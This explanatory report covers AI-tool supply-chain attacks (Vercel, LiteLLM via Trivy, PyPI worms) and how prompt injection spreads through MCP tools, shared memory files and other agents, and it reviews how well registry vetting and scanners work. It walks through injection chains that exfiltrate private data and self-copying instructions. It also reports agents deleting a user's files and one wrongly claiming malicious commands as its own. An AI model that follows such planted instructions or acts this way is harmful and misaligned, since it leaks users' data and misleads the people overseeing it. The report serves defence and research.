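The company that issued stored tokens can cancel them all at once, which helps defenders. But cancelling Drift's tokens did not disable the passwords and keys in the exported records, so each customer had to find and replace those itself.

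### Vercel: an attack through one employee's AI tool

In April 2026, an attacker reached customers of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, through an AI tool that one Vercel employee used. Vercel (2026) traced the incident to a compromise of the tool's maker, Context.ai. The security firm Trend Micro (2026) dates the start of the attack to about February, when a password-stealing program called Lumma Stealer infected Context.ai.

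The employee had connected Context.ai to a Google Workspace account at Vercel. The attacker used Context.ai's access to take over that account and then the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then moved into Vercel's internal systems and read environment variables, the startup settings of customers' applications.

Vercel called the stolen variables "non-sensitive" because customers had not marked them as sensitive, a setting that prevents anyone from reading a value back. Some could still well have been passwords or keys, and Vercel told customers to replace any such values first. It also warned that deleting a project or account would not be enough, because a stolen key could still open other systems.

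Vercel said a limited subset of its customers was affected and later found a small number of additional accounts, but gave no total. It also found a few compromised accounts that seemed unrelated to the incident, which shows how hard it can be to count the victims of a cascade. Together with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security firm Socket, Vercel confirmed that the attacker had not altered any of its npm packages. This check was important because other companies build those packages into their own software. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

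Vercel's customers had no reason to examine Context.ai, and most had probably never heard of it. Vercel reported that the compromise of Context.ai's Google connection may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations.

### LiteLLM: how a security scanner led to an MCP server

Most programs are built from other people's packages, known as dependencies, which have dependencies of their own. An attacker who alters one of these packages can reach everything built on it. Many AI tools depend on LiteLLM, an open-source Python package that connects applications to language models from different companies.

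The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 began with a different product, the open-source security scanner Trivy. Aqua Security, which develops Trivy, gives its account of the first three steps in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain the fourth step in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) as they understood it a few days after the attack.

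1. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated systems on GitHub and obtained an access token with extensive rights.
2. On 1 March, the Trivy team disclosed the break-in and replaced its credentials. It missed some, so the attackers still had access.
3. On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of an add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub, so that projects requesting an old, trusted version received new, malicious code. The code in the add-on stole credentials and then performed the usual scan, so users saw the results they expected.
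4. LiteLLM's build system ran an unpinned copy of Trivy. All the build steps shared one environment, which also contained the long-lasting credentials for publishing LiteLLM, and the malicious scanner could read them.
5. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious releases of LiteLLM to PyPI, 13 minutes apart.

Accounts of the fifth step differ. The security firm CloudSEK reported that LiteLLM's infected build system published the releases, while LiteLLM found that the attackers uploaded them directly. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) fits LiteLLM's version because it traces the compromise to a publishing token exposed through Trivy. CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that the accounts describe different stages of one attack.

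Both releases stole login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords. The security team Unit 42 found that the malicious code also read API keys for OpenAI and Anthropic models. In the first release, the code ran only if an application used a particular part of LiteLLM. In the second, it ran whenever Python started, even for a program that did not use LiteLLM.

FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes a case in which an MCP server did pull in the second release. FutureSearch, which makes AI research tools, had an old MCP server that depended on LiteLLM without specifying a version. When an engineer's code editor, Cursor, started the server, the launcher uvx (the Python counterpart of npx) fetched the newest LiteLLM, which the attackers had uploaded minutes earlier. As with MIOU's fake tools, the attack needed neither prompt injection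 nor a tool call.

The engineer noticed only because the attackers had made a mistake. The malicious code started a new Python process, which ran the code again and started another, until about 11,000 processes had frozen the machine. Without this bug, the theft might have continued for much longer. The engineer asked Claude to investigate. Claude first insisted that the strange commands were its own, but eventually found the package. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the damage was minimal and no user data leaked.

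FutureSearch has since replaced its local server with a remote one, so that a bad dependency can no longer run on users' machines. This protects users' files, but a malicious package on the remote server could steal the data and credentials of every user who connected. FutureSearch argues that it can audit and control one copy more easily than many, which is true as long as it audits and controls that copy before each update.

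### How far the LiteLLM attack spread

Reports differ on how long the malicious LiteLLM releases were available and how often they were downloaded. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the time at about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counts 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI reports more than 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes.

The longer period seems more likely. PyPI estimates that all versions of LiteLLM together normally get about 1,700 downloads a minute. If 119,000 downloads of the malicious releases had taken place within 46 minutes, they would have averaged about 2,600 a minute, well above the normal rate. Over 2 hours and 32 minutes, the average is about 780 a minute, which is plausible. LiteLLM advises users to check anything installed before 16:00 UTC that day, which was more than five hours after the first upload.

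Both totals include repeat downloads by automated build systems, and the first release did nothing on many of the machines that installed it, so neither total is the number of victims. But one infected build system may hold a whole company's credentials, so the number of machines could also understate the harm.

Many of those affected had not chosen LiteLLM. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that listed it as a dependency, and 2,054 of them (88%) would have accepted a malicious release. FutureSearch did not count packages that depend on LiteLLM only through another package, so the full number was higher. LiteLLM said in its notice that MCP servers and agent frameworks could bring the package in unnoticed. The office manager's email package could have installed it even if neither the manager nor the package's author had heard of LiteLLM.

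A few organisations have confirmed that the campaign reached them, including Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company had confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, and unconfirmed reports suggested that this included customers' datasets and details of secret AI projects. If those reports are right, a flaw in Trivy's automation exposed AI companies' secrets by way of LiteLLM and then Mercor. Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected, though it was poorly placed to know the total.

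According to The Hacker News, two more breaches stemmed directly from the Trivy compromise. The security company Checkmarx said that the attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy to get into its GitHub projects, where they published malicious files. The European Union's cybersecurity team concluded with high confidence that the attackers had used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data.

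CloudSEK made the widest estimate of the campaign's reach. It obtained about 434,000 files that it believes the attackers captured, and matched them to more than 2,500 organisations. A match means a file seems to have come from an organisation's systems, not that anyone used a stolen credential there. CloudSEK got the files from confidential sources and wouldn't say whether any of the named organisations disputed the match, so outsiders can't easily check the number.

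PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM releases within hours, but each owner of an infected machine still had to replace its own keys. Salesloft and Salesforce, by contrast, could revoke every Drift token from one place. In July, the FBI advised affected organisations to treat the stolen data and credentials as a continuing danger. It also warned that TeamPCP, the group behind the campaign, was working with other criminals and publishing victims' names to extort them.

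### A worm in MCP-themed packages

The Trivy campaign grew because stolen credentials gave the attackers access to more software. Datadog Security Labs traced its spread from Trivy through npm, Aqua Security's internal GitHub projects and Checkmarx to LiteLLM and, three days later, to Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. PyPI describes a cycle in which malicious code on a developer's machine steals publishing tokens, the attackers use them to infect the developer's own packages, and those packages infect the next developers.

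A worm automates this cycle. In June 2026, a worm called Hades spread itself through PyPI, stealing credentials and publishing them in new GitHub projects. SecurityWeek reported that a second wave on 8 June hit packages for bioinformatics and machine learning, as well as some with MCP in their names. The infected releases appeared on PyPI without a matching version on GitHub, as the malicious LiteLLM releases had.

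The security firm Corgea (2026) lists `openai-mcp`, `langchain-core-mcp`, `instructor-mcp`, `tiktoken-mcp` and `ray-mcp-server` among the packages. These could pass for official servers, but SC Media (2026) reported that the attackers had created `langchain-core-mcp` and other MCP-themed packages as lookalikes. The worm is therefore weak evidence that attackers have taken over many honest MCP providers. The bioinformatics packages, however, were established tools that already had users.

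Counts of the second wave range from 23 package versions to at least 29 packages. They can't both be complete, since every package has at least one version. Socket counted 473 infected package artifacts on npm and PyPI from 1 June onward, but that total covers a family of related worms, and most of the packages had no particular connection to MCP.

The lookalikes could still lead to takeovers of genuine servers. People who install a package named `openai-mcp` are often developers of AI tools, and some of them publish MCP servers. If the worm finds such a developer's publishing token, it can release an infected version of a server that users already trust. Any host that fetches the newest version would run the worm the next time it starts.

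## How does an attack pass from one tool or agent to the next?

The worm in the MCP-themed packages spread by stealing credentials and infecting more code. An attack can also spread through text alone. An agent reads a planted instruction from one tool and follows it using other tools. If the agent shares messages or files with other agents, it can pass the instruction on to them.

### Three permitted calls

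Suppose the office manager connects two more honest servers, one that fetches web pages and one that reads files on the laptop. The manager then asks the agent to look up a supplier's delivery times.

1. The agent calls the web server, which returns the supplier's page. A visitor has left a comment there, addressed to AI agents, that tells them to send the customer list to a certain address for checking.
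2. If the model treats the comment as an instruction, it calls the file server and reads the customer list.
3. The model calls the email server and sends the list to the address in the comment. It also reports the delivery times, so the manager may notice nothing.

The manager had given the agent permission to fetch pages, read files and send email. No single tool could have stolen the list, because the server that fetches pages can't read files and the server that reads files can't send them anywhere. The attack had to combine them, which *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) calls capability chaining. Each step uses one part of what Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* calls the "lethal trifecta".

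The attacker in this example controls no server, but a hostile provider could start the same chain through its own tool's results or through tool poisoning.

The number of possible chains grows faster than the number of tools. If an agent has three tools that take in outside text, four that read private data and two that send data out, there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible chains that use one of each. Adding a fourth tool that takes in outside text, such as a weather tool, raises the total to 4 × 4 × 2 = 32, so anyone who approves that tool also approves eight new chains. Removing the two tools that send data out from the original nine would leave seven tools and no chains.

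A third more chains doesn't necessarily raise the risk by a third, because the chains share tools and depend on the same model, which may resist all of them or none. Some combinations are also too odd to work in practice.

### How many tools could be links?

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools, collected from two public catalogues and a list on GitHub. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions and three reviewers checked its work, leaving 5,666 tools that might be useful in an attack chain. The team ran these in Cursor and confirmed that 1,062 (8.7% of all tools) could do what an attacker would need. Those 1,062 tools belonged to 370 servers, or 27.2% of the total.

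| Part in the chain | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |

Some tools and servers appear in more than one row, and two servers could play all three parts.

The 27.2% includes servers that work as intended, such as file servers that read files, so it is not a rate of flawed servers. It probably undercounts possible links. About 30% of the servers needed accounts with outside services that the team could not easily open, and others needed complicated software to run. The sample also included only servers that npx or uvx can start, so it covers few remote servers.

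The researchers built ten such chains, mostly from popular servers, to test whether they work. They planted an instruction in outside content, then made an ordinary request that caused the agent to read it. Cursor ran every tool call without asking for approval. Nine of the ten chains leaked private data at least once in ten attempts. Across all 100 attempts, 36 succeeded.

The most reliable chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent the file's contents through Gmail, worked eight times out of ten. The chain that never worked read a web page, looked up items on a project board and put them in the name of a folder in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues concluded that chains work better when the tools' functions are related.

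The model made a large difference. The team tested an attack that chained a web page, a file and an email on five hosts, with three wordings of the planted instruction. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the data in 53 of 75 attempts (71%) and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60 (75%). The host also mattered, at least for GPT-4.1, which leaked the data in 9 of 15 attempts in Codex but only 3 of 60 on the other four hosts. The results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are encouraging, but they cover only three fixed wordings.

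### GitHub: one honest server as the whole chain

A chain doesn't need three servers. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), GitHub's official server supplied every link:

1. The researchers opened an issue, which is a public bug report or comment, in a public repository that belonged to a test user. The issue contained a request to publicise the repository's author by adding information from the author's other projects.
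2. The user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the repository's open issues, and the GitHub server returned the planted one.
3. The agent used the same server to read the user's private repositories.
4. It wrote what it had found into a pull request in the public repository, where anyone could read it. The text included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

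The server's code had no flaw. The server returned an issue the user had asked for, opened repositories the user was allowed to read, and created a pull request on the user's behalf. Invariant Labs therefore argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

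Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped the attack at step 3. GitHub (2025) later started scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This would help if an agent tried to publish a token, but it probably would not have stopped the leak in the demonstration, because a salary or a travel plan doesn't look like one.

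A flaw in a legitimate server can let an attack reach systems that the agent has no tool for. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes servers that fetched any address an agent supplied without checking where it led, so anyone who could steer the agent could make the server contact machines on the server owner's internal network. One JPMorgan server had two tools for fetching content, but only one checked addresses against an approved list. The organisations named in the title have fixed their servers, but the researcher who reported the flaws says that five US federal MCP servers still have unresolved findings. Padilla had found the same kind of flaw in a document-processing server in July.

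### Credentials that spread without an attacker

Agents also move secrets between servers without an attack. A password that one server returns stays in the model's context, and the model may include it in a later call to a different server. Acharya and Gupta call this context bleed.

In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents pass credentials from one tool to another. They planted fake credentials in files, databases and web pages, then gave agents ordinary office and programming tasks with eight non-malicious servers. They searched the agents' tool calls for exact copies of the credentials. The main test covered 147 tasks and five models in 3,615 runs.

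The researchers separately counted tasks that required the agent to copy credentials, such as moving an entire project folder. In the other tasks, such as writing a report, the agent could have left the credentials out, but it included them in 11.5% of runs with GPT-5.2, 13.5% with GPT-5.4, 27.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 36.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 41.3% with MiniMax-M2.7. MiniMax-M2.7, which included them most often, also completed the most tasks.

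The route the data took mattered even more than the model. With GPT-5.4, credentials spread in 74.4% of runs in which the agent saved information from a web browser, compared with 2.6% when it wrote a document based on files. Both figures include the tasks that required copying. Credentials probably spread more often from the browser because it returns a whole page at once, so the agent would have to find and remove the secrets itself.

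In most of these tasks, the credential ended up in another file, a database or a script, and no outsider received it. The test didn't include email or cloud storage, so it didn't measure how often a key would leave the company. But if a key is copied into a report and the office manager's agent then emails that report, the email package's author receives the key without having to plant any instruction.

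The team also tried adding rules to the agent's standing instructions. The table shows the percentage of runs in which credentials spread, including the tasks that required copying:

| Added instructions | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 47.2% | 50.9% |
| General privacy reminder | 19.6% | 47.2% | 48.1% |
| Specific rules for each destination | 4.7% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
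| Detailed rules with examples | 1.9% | 12.0% | 26.9% |

A general reminder did little, but in a larger set of runs, detailed rules reduced GPT-5.4's unnecessary copying from 13.9% to 0.3%, and it still completed about 80% of its tasks. MiniMax kept copying credentials in more than a quarter of runs, so a deployer can't assume that the same rules will protect every model.

Software outside the model can also help. Li and colleagues tested a guard that tracked which credentials the agent had read and intervened when the agent tried to write them elsewhere. On the browser tasks with DeepSeek, credentials got through in 51.3% of runs with the guard, down from 79.5% without it. The guard had no clear effect on task completion, but the test had only 39 pairs of runs.

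### Instructions that copy themselves

Some deployers divide a job among several agents. One might read incoming documents, another search a database and a third write code. An attacker who can reach only the first agent needs a way to influence the others.

Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed in *Prompt Infection* that a malicious instruction can spread from one agent to the next by telling each agent to include it in its output. To steal data, the instruction had to take over at least three agents. The first read the instruction in a document and passed it on, the second added private records, and the third wrote code to send the records to the attacker.

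The researchers compared the self-copying instruction with one that didn't copy itself, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, the ordinary instruction rarely got past the second agent, while the self-copying one could go further. When all agents saw the full conversation, copying mattered less. For data theft with more than three agents, the ordinary instruction worked slightly better, probably because the agents didn't also have to copy it.

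In another experiment, between 10 and 50 agents lived in a simulated town and talked in random pairs. One agent started with the malicious instruction. It reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after about five turns, and all 50 in the largest after about eleven. It spread this way only when it also manipulated the agents' memory system into rating it as important. Otherwise, the agents soon forgot the instruction and it stopped spreading.

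These results are mainly of historical interest now because both models are old. But they showed that an agent with no outside contact can still receive an attacker's instruction from another agent it works with.

### Memory files

Many newer agents keep notes in files to continue a task in a later session. An instruction in such a file can remain after the conversation it came from ends, and even after the server that supplied it is removed. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four kinds of attack on agents that research teams demonstrated within ten days in July.

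*AgentWorm* (2026) presents an attack that spreads through both memory and messages. A message persuades an agent to edit its own `AGENTS.md` file, which the agent's software loads at the start of every session. The new text tells the agent to send the same message to other agents. If one of them does not comply at first, the infected agent replies with more arguments. The instruction can also travel in a web page or a skill. Each agent then receives the same file, which avoids copying errors.

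The file an instruction is saved in affects how easily it spreads. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) found that a file's usefulness to an attacker depends on where its text enters the model's input. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues later arranged agents in a chain. Each agent exchanged messages with the next, then forgot the conversation except for what it had saved. According to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026), agents that had saved the instruction in the file that defines their character infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it in an ordinary working file. Those using a working file often failed to pass the instruction on because they never mentioned it again.

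At a 55% infection rate, an instruction that each agent passes to only one other will soon die out. If each agent passes it to two others, it infects 2 × 0.55 = 1.1 new agents on average, just enough to keep spreading. This calculation assumes that all agents are equally susceptible, but they weren't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the instruction from its own file and warned the agent it was connected to, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

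The team also placed one infected agent in a group of six working on a coding project. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash adopted an ideology of AI supremacy from its messages, but Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily. Ideas spread much less when the infected agent could contact only one member of the group, because the instruction then had to survive two steps.

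Agents that resisted an ideology could still take a harmful action. In one run of the chain experiment, Haiku 4.5 agents deleted the contents of a simulated user's home folder, including login keys, after a message described the computer as a shared machine that someone had left untidy.

A one-paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas almost stopped the spread. The researchers then tried more than 150 new versions of the instruction against warned Haiku 4.5 agents, and none got further than one agent. In *MCP-SafetyBench*, by contrast, a safety notice had hardly any effect on attacks overall. Models may recognise a demand to copy a message into memory and send it to others more easily than a false claim about how a tool works, because such a demand is unusual in normal work. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

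### Agents in different organisations

The office manager's agent emails an invoice to a customer's bookkeeper. If the bookkeeper also uses an agent to read email, the two agents are connected, although nobody planned it. A hostile server in the manager's deployment could plant an instruction that travels in the email to the bookkeeper's agent, which has access to other clients' accounts.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Australian government commissioned, sort such connections by who can make rules for them:

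| Setting | Who governs the agents | Who can act against spread |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The organisation governs all of them | The organisation |
| Several organisations with an agreement | Each governs its own, under shared rules | Each organisation, plus whoever runs the shared system |
| Open internet | Nobody governs the whole | Each organisation, plus voluntary cooperation |

The framework calls the spread of malicious instructions between agents "cascading infection". A single organisation can filter what its agents read, have another model rephrase incoming messages, and give each agent fewer permissions. It needs an agreement with its partner to test how the partner's agents respond to an infected message, or to trace an instruction back through the partner's systems, and the manager and the bookkeeper don't have such an agreement.

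Reid and colleagues also asked companies how they use agents. In mid-2026, few were deliberately connecting agents across different parts of their business, and customer-facing agents usually had narrow tasks and strict limits. However, agents interacted by accident through shared documents, calendars and code. The present risk is probably lower than the experiments suggest, but it will grow if companies start connecting their agents deliberately.

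### What has happened outside the laboratory?

Nobody has publicly documented a real-world attack spreading from a hostile MCP server through several agents. Each step has worked in tests, and attackers have tried some of the steps outside the laboratory. The Deadbugz server supplied poisoned tool definitions on the open internet, and one malicious skill on ClawHub was written to spread to other agents, but neither is known to have spread from one victim to another.

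The best evidence of attempted attacks between agents comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A risk assessment cited by Reid and colleagues counted 506 prompt injection attempts there in 72 hours, including 60 copies of one post from a single account. The Hacker News reported that Papadopoulos and colleagues searched archived Moltbook posts and found several attempts to spread an attack from agent to agent, but no successful ones.

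Reports sometimes fail to distinguish demonstrations from incidents. Li and colleagues list the GitHub attack as a real-world incident, although Invariant Labs carried it out on its own test account. They also list a flaw in the MCP server of Asana, a project-management software company. The flaw did expose data from about 1,000 organisations, but it was a failure to keep customers' data apart and did not require an agent to pass on an instruction.

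A real cascade might also go unrecognised. The manager's company would have a record of an ordinary email, and the bookkeeper's firm might later find an unexpected tool call. Neither would have much reason to connect the email or the tool call to a currency converter the manager had installed months before.

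## Can vetting find a bad provider before it is connected?

A deployer could avoid many of these attacks by rejecting a bad provider before the agent runs its code or reads its text. Registries, AI companies and deployers all do some vetting, but listed providers have often been checked less than users might assume.

### What registries and directories check

The official MCP registry mainly checks names. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, each server's name starts with a GitHub account or a web domain, and the publisher has to prove control of that account or domain. The registry stores a description of the server and a pointer to its code. It leaves security scanning to the package registries that hold the code and to the marketplaces that copy its entries.

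GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* explains that publishers must also put the server's registry name inside the package. This makes it hard to list someone else's package as one's own. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* describes a 2026 flaw in the registry's check for that name. If the service storing a container image refused the registry's request because the registry had sent too many, the registry accepted the entry without the check.

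A name check would have kept the developer of `postmark-mcp` from using Postmark's domain, but not from listing the same code under a personal GitHub account. *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* (Model Context Protocol, 2025) advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The registry's maintainers remove malware and spam, often after a community report, but they keep servers with known vulnerabilities.

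Anthropic's directory lists MCP servers as "connectors". Anthropic automatically scans each submission for compliance with its policy and by default lists it with a Community label. If a connector seems highly useful, Anthropic may then select it for a Verified label, which requires reviewers to run every tool. Anthropic therefore chooses connectors for closer review by their usefulness, even though a little-used one could be more dangerous.

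Anthropic says that verification "isn't a security audit" and that developers can change their tools afterwards. Users may still take the checkmark as a guarantee of safety, since most of the people Song and colleagues interviewed said such signs made them more trusting.

Anthropic also rejects tool definitions that contain hidden instructions, interfere with other tools or send the model elsewhere for instructions. These rules cover most of the tool poisoning described earlier, but they only help if the scan recognises it.

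OpenAI checks the publisher's identity more thoroughly. Its *Upload and submit your plugin* requires publishers to verify their identity as a person or business and prove that they control the server's domain. OpenAI scans the tools, and the developer supplies five test cases in which the plugin should act and three in which it should not. The *Plugin guidelines* also exclude plugins that are mainly unofficial connectors to another company's service. That rule would have excluded `postmark-mcp` if a reviewer had noticed that Postmark was not involved with it.

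GitHub's registry had only 44 servers when GitHub published its guide. To be included, developers had to publish in the official MCP registry and then email GitHub. The guide doesn't mention a code review. It recommends judging servers by their stars and by whether a verified organisation publishes them. Verification is useful evidence of a publisher's identity, but MIOU's operators faked their stars.

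Docker (2025) uses two AI agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to review the source code of each new local server and each update, and people make the final decision. A critical finding blocks the change, while a high or medium one only produces a warning. The code might contain a prompt injection aimed at the reviewing agent, so Docker runs the agent without direct internet access or secret keys.

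By December 2025, these reviews had found several security problems but nothing malicious. Docker didn't report testing the reviews on known malicious servers, so it is unclear whether there were no malicious servers to find or the reviews missed them. Docker also lists remote servers, which run on other companies' machines.

### A company's own approved list

A company can review servers itself and put the ones it accepts in an internal registry. According to GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025), the registry is only a recommendation until an administrator turns on a policy that restricts developers to the servers in it.

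A host that refuses every server missing from the company's approved list can stop attacks that bypass public registries, as MIOU's did. Such a host would not have started the fake crypto tools. But the list protects only the hosts that enforce it, and GitHub began enforcement with Visual Studio Code. A malicious server can also get onto the list if the review misses it.

### What different checks can detect

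An identity check can expose an impostor, but not someone with bad intentions who uses their real identity. A source review can find harmful code if the reviewer understands what the program is supposed to do. The line added to `postmark-mcp` was valid code for sending an email, and it was suspicious only because it sent a hidden copy that no user had asked for. A scan of tool definitions looks for instructions to the model and doesn't examine what the code does.

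Anthropic's functional test requires each tool to return a successful response when given valid inputs. `postmark-mcp` would have passed this test unless the tester had also inspected the outgoing message.

The table shows how these checks would probably have fared against attacks from earlier sections:

| Attack | Identity check | Source review | Definition scan | Test run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
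| MIOU's fake crypto tools | Unlikely to help | Could find the hidden task | No | Yes, if the tester monitors downloads |
| `postmark-mcp` | Only if the directory bans unofficial connectors | Could find the added line | No | Only if the tester inspects the outgoing email |
| Adding tool that requests a private key | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tester reads the full call |
| Remote accounting server that changes a bank account number | No | No, if the published code is clean | No | Only if it cheats during the test |

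### How well do scanners perform?

Much of the evidence on scanners comes from skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from the marketplace ClawHub. The first, VirusTotal, checks files with about 70 antivirus engines. The second, a static scanner, searches for patterns such as dangerous commands. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, uses a language model to assess what a skill's instructions would let an agent do.

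| Scanner | Skills flagged | Share of all skills | Flagged among 206 that ClawHub rated malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.7% | 150 |
| Static scanner | 4,434 | 6.6% | 26 |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.7% | 14 |

Between them, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, but only 468 were flagged by all three. VirusTotal and SkillSpector both flagged 3,286 skills. If their results had been unrelated, the expected overlap would still have been about 2,545 (5,225 × 32,856 / 67,453).

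The scanners disagree mainly because they check for different things. SkillSpector gave its maximum risk score to a skill that openly copies the user's meeting notes to local files, while ClawHub rated the same skill clean. The score reflected the access the skill needs and didn't mean that the skill was malicious. A deployer that blocked everything SkillSpector flagged would lose 32.7% of the skills that ClawHub rated clean.

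ClawHub's ratings came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results, and the published data contain no human ratings to check them against, so the last column of the table is not a detection rate. In 50 of the 206 malicious cases, no scanner had flagged the skill, and the model relied on other evidence, such as the skill's origin.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, had a more direct test. They collected 100 known malicious skills and 100 popular harmless ones, then compared their own scanner, MalSkills, with five others:

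| Scanner | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MalSkills | 92% | 5% |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner | 96% | 23% |
| Caterpillar | 82% | 40% |
| Skill-Security-Scan | 40% | 50% |
| MASB, from the study by Liu and colleagues | 9% | 10% |
| Nova-Proximity | 4% | 25% |

The last three flagged harmless skills more often than malicious ones. Cisco's percentages exclude skills that its scanner rated merely suspicious. The malicious skills all came from attacks that were already public, so new attacks may be harder to detect.

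Even a good scanner can produce mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. At the 0.16% share that Liu and colleagues found, 16 skills in 10,000 would be malicious. Going by the table, Cisco's scanner would find about 15 of the 16 and also flag about 2,300 harmless skills, so a reviewer would have to reject about 150 false alarms for every malicious skill found.

MalSkills flagged 620 of 150,108 skills from seven registries, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious. The other 220 were about 0.15% of all the skills, far below the scanner's 5% false-alarm rate on the benchmark. The benchmark rate is probably higher because its popular skills do more things that look risky, such as installing software or running scheduled jobs. The team couldn't measure how many malicious skills the scanner missed.

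Of the 400 confirmed skills, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that already claimed to run security checks: 230 from ClawHub, 25 from Skills Directory and 7 from Skills.sh. Wang and colleagues concluded that the existing checks were insufficient. Some of the skills may have been older than the checks, and the registries had not yet confirmed the findings. The count also doesn't measure how many attacks the checks had blocked. But it shows that a user can't treat a listing in a scanned registry as proof of safety.

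In an October study, *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 6,309 skills in full. People then read every file in 140 randomly chosen skills that the model had rated benign, and found no missed threats. This puts the miss rate among skills rated benign below about 2.1%, with 95% confidence. Roughly 6,000 skills were rated benign, so a miss rate at that limit would mean about 125 missed threats.

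### Do these results apply to MCP servers?

A reviewer can download and read a local MCP server's package, just as with a skill that contains scripts. Scanners that look for password theft or hidden downloads should work on both, but they may raise more false alarms on servers, because many legitimate servers run commands and contact outside services. Servers can also assemble their tool definitions while running, and Kraishan's scanner recovered definitions from fewer than a third of the repositories it searched for them.

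Vetting results are much less useful for remote servers, whose running code may differ from the published source. A server that answers correctly but secretly copies every invoice looks the same from outside as an honest one.

Some downloadable packages have a similar weakness. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, describe a skill from the social network Moltbook that checks for new versions of its instructions every few hours. They found no attack in it, but Moltbook's operator could later replace the harmless instructions with malicious ones. Among the skills they confirmed as malicious, 21% loaded outside content that a reviewer couldn't verify in advance.

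A provider can also make a server behave well during a test. The Deadbugz server waited for three tool calls before misbehaving, but it could have waited for 300, or for a particular date or customer. Wang and colleagues point out that test runs miss behaviour they don't trigger and that some malware can detect a test environment.

Reviewers of remote servers may accidentally identify themselves to the provider. OpenAI requires developers whose plugins need a login to supply a dedicated test account, and Anthropic's reviewers email the developer for access. A dedicated account is a practical way to test such a service, but a hostile provider could give that account honest results and cheat everyone else. Reviewers could reduce the problem by also testing through an ordinary customer account that the provider doesn't know is theirs.

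### Can vetting still stop careless attackers?

Vetting can be useful even if it misses some attackers, because many of them reuse the same malicious code. Once a registry identifies one copy, it can block the rest with little extra work. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 malicious skills from ClawHub's archive, of which only 100 were distinct. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues traced more than 40 skills with the same pattern to a single party.

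Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, of the security firm Snyk, recommend that marketplaces hold back any skill with a critical warning until a person has reviewed it. Their three critical-level detectors each flagged at least 90% of the 76 malicious skills they had confirmed, and none of the 100 most popular skills on Skills.sh. The detection rate is partly circular, because they had used the same scanner to find the malicious skills. The detectors may also raise false alarms on less popular skills.

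Manual review would also take a lot of work. The detectors gave 13.4% of the skills in the Snyk study a critical warning. At that rate, reviewers would have to check about 9,000 of ClawHub's 67,453 skills. Marketplaces could reduce that number by grouping copies and reviewing each group once.

Registries also have to act on what reviewers find, since better scanners would not speed up removal. Eight of the 76 malicious skills were still available when Snyk published its report, and another team had already reported some with the same patterns.

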